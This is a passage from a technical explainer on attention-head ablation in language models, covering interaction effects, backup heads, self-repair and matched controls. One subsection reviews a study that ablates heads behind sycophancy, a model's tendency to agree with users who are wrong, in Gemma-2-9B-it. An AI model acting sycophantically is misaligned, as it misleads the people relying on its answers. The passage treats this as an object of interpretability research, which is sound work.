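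Biologists use similar reasoning about double mutants. If two genes belong to one pathway, deleting either should disable it, and deleting the other should then change nothing. *Genetic Evidence for Roles of Yeast Mitotic Cyclins at Single-Stranded Gaps* applies this rule but multiplies independent effects, so a 20-fold effect and a 10-fold effect should give a 200-fold effect. By that standard, the product example shows no interaction, because the single ablations leave 40% and 50% of the step and the joint ablation leaves exactly 20%. Inferring a common pathway is also unreliable, because double mutants that are healthier than expected occur more often between different pathways than within one, according to *A high-resolution gene expression atlas of epistasis between gene-specific transcription factors*. Joint effects smaller than expected also appear in *Synthetic ablations in the C.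 elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019), which simulated removing every possible pair of 279 neurons from the worm. In 190 of the pairs, removing either neuron alone made the worm lose control of one muscle. In four of these pairs, removing both neurons also affected only one muscle instead of two, because each removal affected the same muscle.

### A case where the ratio misleads

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-it three sycophantic personas, one seeking harmony, one seeking approval and one avoiding conflict. They then set the outputs of attention heads to zero and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed.

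The effect of removing six important heads together was 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their separate effects, depending on the persona. This ratio would be 1/6, or about 0.17, if all six heads were essential to the same step. Jain and colleagues concluded that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely, but in that case the ratio should exceed 1, because removing each head alone would do little damage and removing all of them would do more than the sum.

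A shared step is still not an adequate explanation, as the results for pairs of heads under the harmony-seeking persona show.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
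| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call the last three pairs strongly redundant. The ratios for these pairs are below 1/2, the minimum for two heads that share a step. Removing both heads therefore moved the predictions less than removing one of them alone, which neither a shared step nor backup explains.

A simpler explanation is that the score, KL divergence, measures the size of a change in the predictions but not its direction. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change. Suppose two ablations change the logits by equal amounts and their effects add exactly. If both shift the predictions in the same direction, the joint change is twice as large as each separate change and its divergence is four times as large, so the ratio of the joint divergence to the sum of the separate ones is 2. If the directions are unrelated, the ratio is 1. If they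 are opposite, the changes cancel and the ratio is 0.

All six ratios lie within this range, so the heads could have purely additive effects on the logits. The high ratios would then come from ablations that push the predictions in similar directions, and the low ones from ablations that partly cancel. The same cancellation could explain the result for the six heads, and its closeness to 1/6 may be a coincidence. Comparing the logit changes would test whether the effects are additive.

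The ratio also depends heavily on which heads the group includes. When Jain and colleagues removed ten heads instead of six, the ratio rose to between 0.96 and 1.48. Removing even these ten had less than 5% of the effect of removing the whole layer.

### Testing for a shared step

A better test measures the supposed step directly, which for heads 5.5 and 8.6 is steering later heads' attention away from "John". A researcher can record how much the Name Movers attend to each name in four runs: with neither head ablated, with each ablated alone, and with both ablated. If the heads share this step, each single ablation should shift attention towards "John".

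The researcher then repeats the three ablations while restoring the step, here by forcing the later heads at the last position to use their attention weights from the intact run. If both heads work only through this step, none of the ablations should now lower the score.

| Explanation | Effect of the ablations on the step | Effect of restoring the step |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads are needed for the step | Either ablation damages it | All three drops disappear |
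| Either head is enough for the step | Only the joint ablation does much damage | The joint drop disappears; the single drops were already small |
| The heads serve separate steps, and the score has a floor | Only one of the single ablations damages it | Only that head's drop disappears |
| Ablation causes general damage | Either ablation damages it, along with unrelated steps | Much of each drop remains |

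The restored quantity has to be specific to the step. Restoring the whole final vector at the last position would eliminate the drop from any ablation. A control ablation can catch this mistake. For example, removing Name Mover 10.0 should still lower the score when the attention weights are restored, because restoring the weights does not restore the name that this head copies.

The researcher also has to restore the attention of every later head that the ablation affects. S-Inhibition heads affect the Negative Name Movers as well as the Name Movers, so restoring only the three Name Movers could leave part of each drop in place. The researcher can then recalculate the interaction from the restored runs to find how much of the overlap arose at this step. If heads 5.5 and 8.6 overlap only in directing later attention, their interaction should shrink from −0.50 to nearly zero. Any remaining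 interaction must come from another route.

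## Redundant heads and self-repair: when the joint damage exceeds the sum

Two heads are redundant, or in an OR relation, when either is enough to carry out a step. Ablating one does no damage because the other still carries out the step, but ablating both causes a drop equal to everything the step contributes.

The product example from the last section has a counterpart here. Let the step be worth K, and let a and b again measure how much arrives from each head:

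y = K × [a + (1 − a) × b]

Head B makes up whatever head A fails to supply. Suppose ablating A removes a fraction p of a, and ablating B removes a fraction q of b. Each ablation alone leaves y at K, but ablating both lowers y by Kpq, so the interaction is +Kpq. The interaction was −Kpq for a step that needs both heads. The table uses the earlier numbers, with K = 10, p = 0.6 and q = 0.5.

| Relation | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction |
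|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed (AND) | 6 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Either head enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |

Researchers use "redundant" in two senses. In the first, one head can do the other's work, so the joint drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops. In the second, the two effects only overlap. Jain and colleagues used the word this way for pairs of heads whose joint effect was smaller than the sum. These interactions have opposite signs, so a claim of redundancy is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the sign. Here "redundant" has only the first sense, an OR relation.

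### The backup Name Movers

Wang and colleagues discovered redundancy in the name circuit by accident. They had found three Name Movers, the heads that copied the right name to the output. When they ablated all three at once to check for any others they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then ablated the Name Movers and measured again which heads affected the output directly. They called the eight heads with the largest effects Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resemble Name Movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. The other two mainly copy "John", one from its first mention and one from its second.

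Gong and colleagues later measured the drops needed to calculate an interaction. The intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single-head drops | Joint drop | Joint drop divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Ablating the two groups separately causes drops of 0.28 and 0.30, which sum to 0.58, but ablating them together causes a drop of 1.30. The interaction between the groups is therefore +0.72. Within each group, the joint drop is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual drops, so heads outside the Name Movers seem to provide most of the compensation when a Name Mover is ablated.

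A drop of 0.28 is 11% of the intact logit difference, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates, on which the intact model scored 3.56, while Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and one template, on which the intact score was lower. The lower score explains some of the gap, since 0.28 would be only 8% of 3.56. Neither group varied these factors separately, so the rest is unexplained. The drop also varied within Gong and colleagues' study, and was 0.23, or 9%, in another run that reduced the Name Movers' outputs to zero.

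Gong and colleagues also compared the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference before and after ablating the Name Movers.

| Heads | Intact model | Name Movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight Backup Name Movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The backup heads roughly triple their contribution, but the other 133 heads together make up slightly more of the loss. Those 133 include the two Negative Name Movers, which normally lower the score of the right name. Some of the apparent backup may therefore come from these two heads lowering that score less when other heads raise it less.

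### Testing a circuit for missing backups

A circuit can be missing a redundant head and still be faithful. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and the researcher has found only one. That route alone reproduces the model's performance, so the circuit looks complete. But if the researcher ablates that route, the circuit fails while the full model still reaches the answer through the other.

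Wang and colleagues turned this into a test of completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a low score for every K. There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways: at random, one whole class of heads at a time, and by a greedy search that added whichever head increased the score most.

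The circuit passed the test for random sets of heads and whole classes, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. A circuit can therefore include the known backups and still respond to some ablations very differently from the model.

The test does show why the backups belong in the circuit. The smaller circuit without Backup and Negative Name Movers was more faithful, but it failed the test even when the heads removed were random sets or whole classes.

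Ablating a redundant head alone has no effect, so Wang and colleagues also needed another way to show that each head in the circuit was necessary. Their minimality test lets researchers ablate other heads first. In the example with two routes, a head in one route becomes essential once the other route has been ablated. For every head in the circuit, there was some choice of other heads to ablate first that made ablating the head change the score by at least 1% of the intact model's logit difference, though for some heads the change was small.

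### What self-repair measures

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this kind of compensation on ordinary text. They resample-ablated one head at a time and compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's own direct effect:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Together, everything after the head made up 0.3 of the lost 0.5.

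In Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers had positive self-repair on average over a million tokens of the model's training data, and the same was true of other model families. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating an important head still tended to lower the score. This makes self-repair less of a problem for researchers looking for circuits, who mainly need to know whether a head matters, because an incomplete repair may change the size of the drop without hiding it.

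One cause of self-repair is the rescaling by the final normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ is the divisor afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

S/S′ is usually above 1, because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the final vector. Suppose the original logit is 10, ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% change in the divisor offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss.

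The choice of replacement affects this mechanism. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effects were largest. The divisor decreased for 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

They estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting each token's figure to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, the two readings give 0.15 and 0.09. The figure is only a rough indication, which is how they treat it.

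### Erasers and backups

Another cause is a later component that partly cancels an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda found neurons in the final MLP that oppose a head's output and do so less when the head is ablated. They call this change anti-erasure. In their example, an earlier component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Ablating the earlier component removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

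An eraser of this kind and a true backup can produce the same self-repair and interaction. In both cases in the table, ablating an earlier head that contributes 1 causes a drop of 0.3.

| Later component | Drop: earlier head | Drop: later component | Drop: both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser: contributes −0.7, or 0 without the earlier head | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| Backup: contributes 0, or 0.7 without the earlier head | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.7 |

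Self-repair is 0.7 in both rows. But ablating the eraser alone improves the score, and ablating it along with the earlier head does no further harm, whereas ablating the backup along with the earlier head removes the whole contribution. A positive interaction is therefore not enough to identify a backup. The researcher also needs the drop from ablating each head alone.

A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one ablated head restored 10% of that head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that contribute to the repair vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

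Self-repair also varies widely from token to token. For a single head, it can be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another. In the second case, ablating the head improves the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

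### Why models compensate at all

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads came from dropout. Dropout regularly removes random components during training, so training favors models that learn substitutes for them.

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They resample-ablated whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. In their examples, ablating an important layer caused one later attention layer to contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs that had been suppressing the answer also suppressed it less.

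Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation. It may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2 small, but results from a different model can't show whether it did. Testing this would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

Rushing and Nanda offer another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. Several heads can copy a name, and the first to do so also leaves a signal that the name has been copied. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head copies the name instead. As evidence, they gave the Backup Name Movers the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. However, previous-token and induction heads do not seem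 to have such substitutes, so the hypothesis probably covers only some tasks.

### Finding backups by ablating the main heads first

The OR formula shows why backups are hard to find in an intact model. When a is 1, y equals K whatever the value of b. Changing B's output slightly or removing B therefore has no effect, so B looks exactly like a head that plays no part in the task. Gong and colleagues use a model of this kind to prove that no score based only on a head's own activation, its gradient and its single-head drop can always distinguish a backup from an uninvolved head.

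Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head twice:

1. Choose the main heads, here the three Name Movers, and run the intact model.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record how the model's logits change.
3. Ablate the main heads together and use the resulting logits as a new baseline.
4. With the main heads still ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads as well and record the change from the new baseline.
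5. Convert both changes into sizes and subtract the first from the second. The heads whose effects grow most are the candidate backups.

If v(i) is the change in the logit of token i, and p(i) is the intact model's probability for that token, the size of the change is

size = sum over tokens i of p(i) × (v(i) − average v)²

The average uses the same probabilities as weights, so changes to likely tokens count for more. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the result. The method works without a known correct answer, but it can't distinguish heads that help from heads that harm, so a head whose harmful effect grows will rank as highly as a backup head.

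Gong and colleagues tested how well the ranking recovers the eight documented backups. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single-head ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best importance score from the intact model, based on gradients | 0.665 |
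| Effect after ablating the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Subtracting the intact effect matters because some heads have large effects both before and after the Name Movers are gone.

To check that the method does not respond to just any damage, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in the drop they caused and in how much they changed the output. When these sets replaced the Name Movers as the main heads, the average AUC was about 0.40, so the backups appear only when the researcher ablates the Name Movers.

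Even with a score of 0.941, only four of the first eight heads on the list were documented backups. The comparison with 0.665 also covers only measures of importance. Ranking heads by how much they attend to "Mary" in the intact model scores 0.96, but this works only if the researcher already knows what a Name Mover does.

The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by ablating the same three heads. Gong and colleagues addressed this with a second list of five idle heads, chosen only by their attention, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that list.

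They then tested whether the selected heads compensate. After ablating the Name Movers, they fixed the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their pre-ablation values so these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they did the same to the documented backups. Evidence from other parts of the model is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the method's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

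### Release or response

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the view that self-repair has no single explanation. They argue that the heads and neurons that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that weakening the component reduces this opposition in proportion.

They asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the verdict. For every true statement they had a false partner with the same wording apart from one fact. This let them set such a neuron to any value on the line between its activations on the two statements. They call the position on this line the dose:

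dose = 2 × (value − midpoint) / (own activation − partner's activation)

Ablations also have doses. A dose of +1 leaves the model intact, a dose of 0 sets the activation to the midpoint, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the opposite statement. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on every true statement and 1 on every false one, the midpoint is 3.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on a true statement | Dose on a false statement |
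|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 5 or 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample | 5 or 1 at random | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |

Only mean ablation removes the neuron's signal here. Zero ablation reverses it on true statements and strengthens it on false ones, and resampling either changes nothing or reverses it completely. Activations vary, so even mean ablation gives different doses on different prompts. For Name Mover 9.6, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

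Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict at different doses. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the component contributes at the midpoint, and the slope γ measures how it responds to the earlier neuron. Components with a negative slope are counterweights, which contribute more as the signal weakens, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on. Of the 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

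The experimenters repeated the test on the name task by changing the dose of heads 9.6 and 9.9 together. Seven of ten heads in layers 10 and 11 followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Negative Name Mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.886. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 did not measurably respond. The other Negative Name Mover, 11.10, had a curved response, which became straight when the experimenters also controlled 10.7.

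An independent result from Gong and colleagues is consistent with this. They scaled the Name Movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter and measured the average drop from ablating a documented backup at each step. The drop grew by almost the same amount each time, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups as a group therefore respond even when the Name Movers' outputs are only partly reduced.

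However, a straight line is consistent with either an eraser or a backup. In the OR formula, B contributes K × (1 − a) × b, which also rises in a straight line as a falls. B would count as a counterweight even though it contributes nothing in the intact model and opposes nothing. The name "counterweight" suits head 10.7, which pushes against the right answer, but it suits head 10.2 less well, because ablating 10.2 from the intact model slightly lowers the score.

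The evidence for the law has other limits. The half doses lie between the fitted ones, and a slightly curved line predicted them better than the law did. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, where some zero ablations fall. Apart from the name task, the experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts. The researchers chose the 81 components because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they acknowledge that some components might become active only after an ablation.

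Uneven doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text. Counterweights also cannot explain all self-repair. Some of the heads that Rushing and Nanda ablated had no later component to respond, so only the final normalisation could hide the loss. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. This does not contradict the higher figure for ablated heads, because their intervention changes a neuron's signal without necessarily shortening the final vector. Proportional release looks like a common mechanism, and the 2024 conclusion that self-repair has several mechanisms still stands.

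### Which heads deserve the name "backup"

Wang and colleagues chose the Backup Name Movers for their large direct effects after the ablation, whether or not those effects had increased. Two of these, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in layer 9, no later than any of the Name Movers, so ablating the Name Movers cannot change what these two heads write.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head's drop grows once all three Name Movers are ablated. The table shows their results beside the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues.

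| Head | Drop in the intact model | Growth once the Name Movers are ablated | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (Negative Name Mover) | −1.25 | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.18 | +0.10 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | +0.11 | 0.02 or less in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | +0.11 | 0.02 or less in size | −0.004 (not reliable) |
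| 9.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 or less in size | |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are three of the four heads that most resemble Name Movers, but each has about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are working, so they are better described as weak Name Movers than as backups.

Head 10.2 fits the backup label much better, since the drop from ablating it rises from 0.05 in the intact model to 0.31 once the Name Movers are ablated. Ablating head 11.2 helps the intact model but causes a drop of 0.24 once the Name Movers are gone. The largest increase is for head 10.7, which no one calls a backup. The two studies agree on the three heads that respond most, even though they used different replacements and measures, and Ahmad and colleagues did not ablate Name Mover 10.0.

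Similar behaviour by two heads in the intact model is therefore weak evidence that they are redundant. Both can copy the same name and still make separate contributions that add up.

### Keeping only one head

Another way to expose redundancy is to ablate every head in a layer except one, the reverse of the usual experiment. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, did this in a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Given two labelled images, the model had to label a third from one of the same two classes. It reached 99.99% accuracy using induction heads in its second layer.

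Removing any one of these heads except Head 3 made almost no difference. Accuracy was about 98% with Head 3 removed, and also with only Head 3 left. Several heads performed well when the other seven were removed, although most would have looked useless from single-head ablation. Accuracy with only one head left also tracked how strongly that head attended to the right label, a relationship that did not show up in the accuracy drops from removing single heads.

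Singh and colleagues call the heads additive, meaning that the weaker heads together can make up for the loss of Head 3, but the heads' effects on accuracy still interact. Removing Head 3 lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, as does removing the other seven. If these effects added, removing all eight would leave accuracy at about 96%. But the first layer contributes almost nothing directly to the answer by the end of training, so without the second layer the model should do no better than guess between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. The joint drop would then be about 50 points rather than 4, which is strongly super-additive.

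The heads' contributions to the logits may still add, because when accuracy is near its ceiling, the correct answer's logit can lose much of its lead with little effect on accuracy. Measuring the logit difference in the same four conditions would show whether they add.

This model also developed redundant heads without dropout. Singh and colleagues trained versions with only one working second-layer head. Each version learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the original. Spare heads may therefore arise because they speed up learning, even if the finished model does not need them.

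Keeping only one head measures what that head contributes alone, whereas an ordinary ablation measures what the model loses when only that head is removed. If two heads are fully redundant, keeping either one gives K, and removing either one loses nothing. If both heads are essential to a step, removing either one loses K, but keeping either one gives zero because neither can do anything alone. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the first layer intact, so that each induction head still received the previous-token information it needed. An S-Inhibition head would look useless if it were the only one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads kept, since it would have no signal to pass on and no Name Mover head to influence.

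## Ablating groups of heads: controls, shared members and circuits that are not unique

Ablating one head at a time misses heads that have substitutes, and there are too many combinations of heads to test them all. Researchers often ablate a group of heads at once, choosing heads that seem to do the same job or to work together.

A large drop shows that the model depends on something in the group, but not that every member matters, because one essential head could cause the whole drop. It also does not show that the researcher picked the right heads. Removing 200 of a model's 1,000 heads will usually hurt performance whichever heads are chosen, so the drop is hard to interpret without comparing it to the drop from removing other groups of the same size.

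### Matched controls

The standard controls are random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the group being tested. Matching by layer matters because a head in an early layer feeds many later components, while a head in the last layer feeds almost none.

The number of random groups limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the chosen group were just another random group, it would still do more damage than all n of the others with probability 1/(n + 1), which is about 17% with 5 random groups, 5% with 20 and 0.1% with 1,000.

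Small numbers of random groups can also give inconsistent results. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tests groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. It compares them with 20 random groups matched by layer, and with 20 matched both by layer and by how much the heads attend to the image. One group beat all 20 controls matched on both, but not all 20 matched only by layer. Closer matching should normally make a control harder to beat, so this result may just reflect which heads were drawn at random.

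As with pairs of heads, researchers should measure a group's drop on prompts they did not use to choose it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ranks 144 heads separately on two sets of prompts, and the rankings have a correlation of 0.974. The top five heads on one set also had much larger effects on the other set than random heads did (p = 0.001 with 1,000 random draws).

Testing the ablated model on an unrelated task helps to rule out general damage. If a group of heads is specific to completing names, for example, removing it should not affect the model's arithmetic.

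Such checks can rule out a plausible grouping. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tend to be active together and compared the damage from ablating each group with that from ablating matched random heads. The groups passed this test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs, the grouping was 3.05 standard deviations stronger than random groupings, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions.

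### Shared heads and overlapping effects

Two groups of heads can overlap by sharing heads, or by containing different heads whose effects coincide. Either kind of overlap can make the drop from ablating both groups together smaller than the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone.

Suppose three heads each contribute 1 to the score and their effects add exactly. Group A contains heads 1 and 2, and group B contains heads 2 and 3. Ablating either group causes a drop of 2, but ablating both causes a drop of 3 instead of 4, because the sum counts head 2 twice. The heads do not interact at all. The formula for the interaction between two groups therefore needs an extra term when they share members:

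I(A,B) = D(A ∪ B) − D(A) − D(B) + D(A ∩ B)

Here A ∪ B contains every head in either group, and A ∩ B contains only the shared heads. In the example, the interaction is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The researcher has to measure the drop from ablating the shared heads, not just count them.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that shared members had a large effect on their results. They studied 12 Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites, then an eleventh word whose opposite the model has to supply.

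They compared induction heads with function-vector heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Function-vector heads write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite", and adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for each role. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much the head attended to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer.

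The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and shared 5–15% of their members in the other five. But function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, around the 90th to 95th percentile in most models, and induction heads tended to have high function-vector scores, so longer lists would share more heads.

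In the main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with those that had the highest scores of one kind, and compared this with ablating random heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They had not used 11 of these tasks to score the heads. They also added eight more tasks, though four of those were variations on the original tasks.

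Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The effects of removing function-vector heads and induction heads converged as the groups grew, possibly because the groups shared members. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random groups of 20% would share about 41 of their 205 heads, and groups chosen by correlated scores would share more.

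To separate the groups, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but spared any that were among the top 2% of function-vector heads, about 20 heads in a model of this size. They also removed the heads with the highest function-vector scores while sparing the top 2% of induction heads.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the induction heads' original effect had therefore come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

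The correlation may come from how the heads develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started with high induction scores, which then declined.

Changing the performance measure reverses the ranking. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the exclusion experiment with Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads then had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either group had little more effect than ablating random heads.

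This result is plausible because the two measures test different kinds of in-context learning, and induction heads can be important for one without being important for the other. Later tokens in ordinary text often repeat earlier names and phrases, which an induction head can help to copy. Copying is less useful for answering a new example, because the answer may not appear anywhere in the prompt.

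### What exclusion cannot settle

Excluding shared heads avoids counting them twice, but it does not measure how the remaining groups interact. Suppose accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 78% without the induction group and 40% without the function-vector group. If the effects add, removing both groups leaves 38%. If the induction heads partly compensate for the loss of the function-vector heads, removing both leaves less than 38%. The small effect of removing the induction heads alone is consistent with either result.

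The two groups could also feed the same later step, and their effects would then overlap even if they shared no heads. If that step needed both groups, removing the induction heads should do clear damage, but in the larger models it did not. However, the heads left in place include some that score highly on both measures, and these may still supply enough of the induction signal for the step to work.

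Exclusion also cannot show which ability makes those heads important, because ablating a head removes everything it does. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the effect to the function-vector mechanism because function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction matter, while induction heads outside the top 2% for function vectors barely matter. This is good evidence about the heads they ablated but only indirect evidence about the heads they excluded.

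### A community of heads and its parts

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* chooses groups of heads from the model's weights alone. It measures how well the directions in which each head writes match the directions that later heads read, links the pairs with unusually strong matches, and divides the resulting network into communities. The study then mean-ablates the community that contains most of the strongest induction heads.

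The score is the gain from repetition. A prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and the gain is the model's average loss on the first block minus its average loss on the copy. In GPT-2 small the gain is 12.40 nats, the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms.

Removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain, depending on the model. In three of the six models, one or two of these heads are outside the community. The table leaves them out so that the community is compared only with heads that belong to it. Each figure is the percentage of the gain that was destroyed, and the last two columns give medians over five random groups.

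| Model | Induction heads in the community | Rest of the community | Sum | Whole community | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7 | 100.5 | 164.2 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
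| Pythia-160M | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

In four of the models, the effects of the parts sum to well over the effect of the whole community. In Pythia-160M, using all five induction heads would exaggerate the excess, raising it from 24 percentage points to 66. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, the effects of the parts sum to less than the effect of the whole.

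The controls are convincing for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, where random groups destroyed only 2–3% of the gain. In GPT-Neo, random groups matched by layer destroyed almost as much as the community did, so the study treats that model as a caveat rather than evidence.

In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads and more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so a control matched by layer must include some of the community's own heads, in this case 222. Ablating this control destroyed 90.5% of the gain, while ablating random heads from outside the community destroyed only 2.9%. The second control is not matched by layer, so it cannot rule out an effect of depth.

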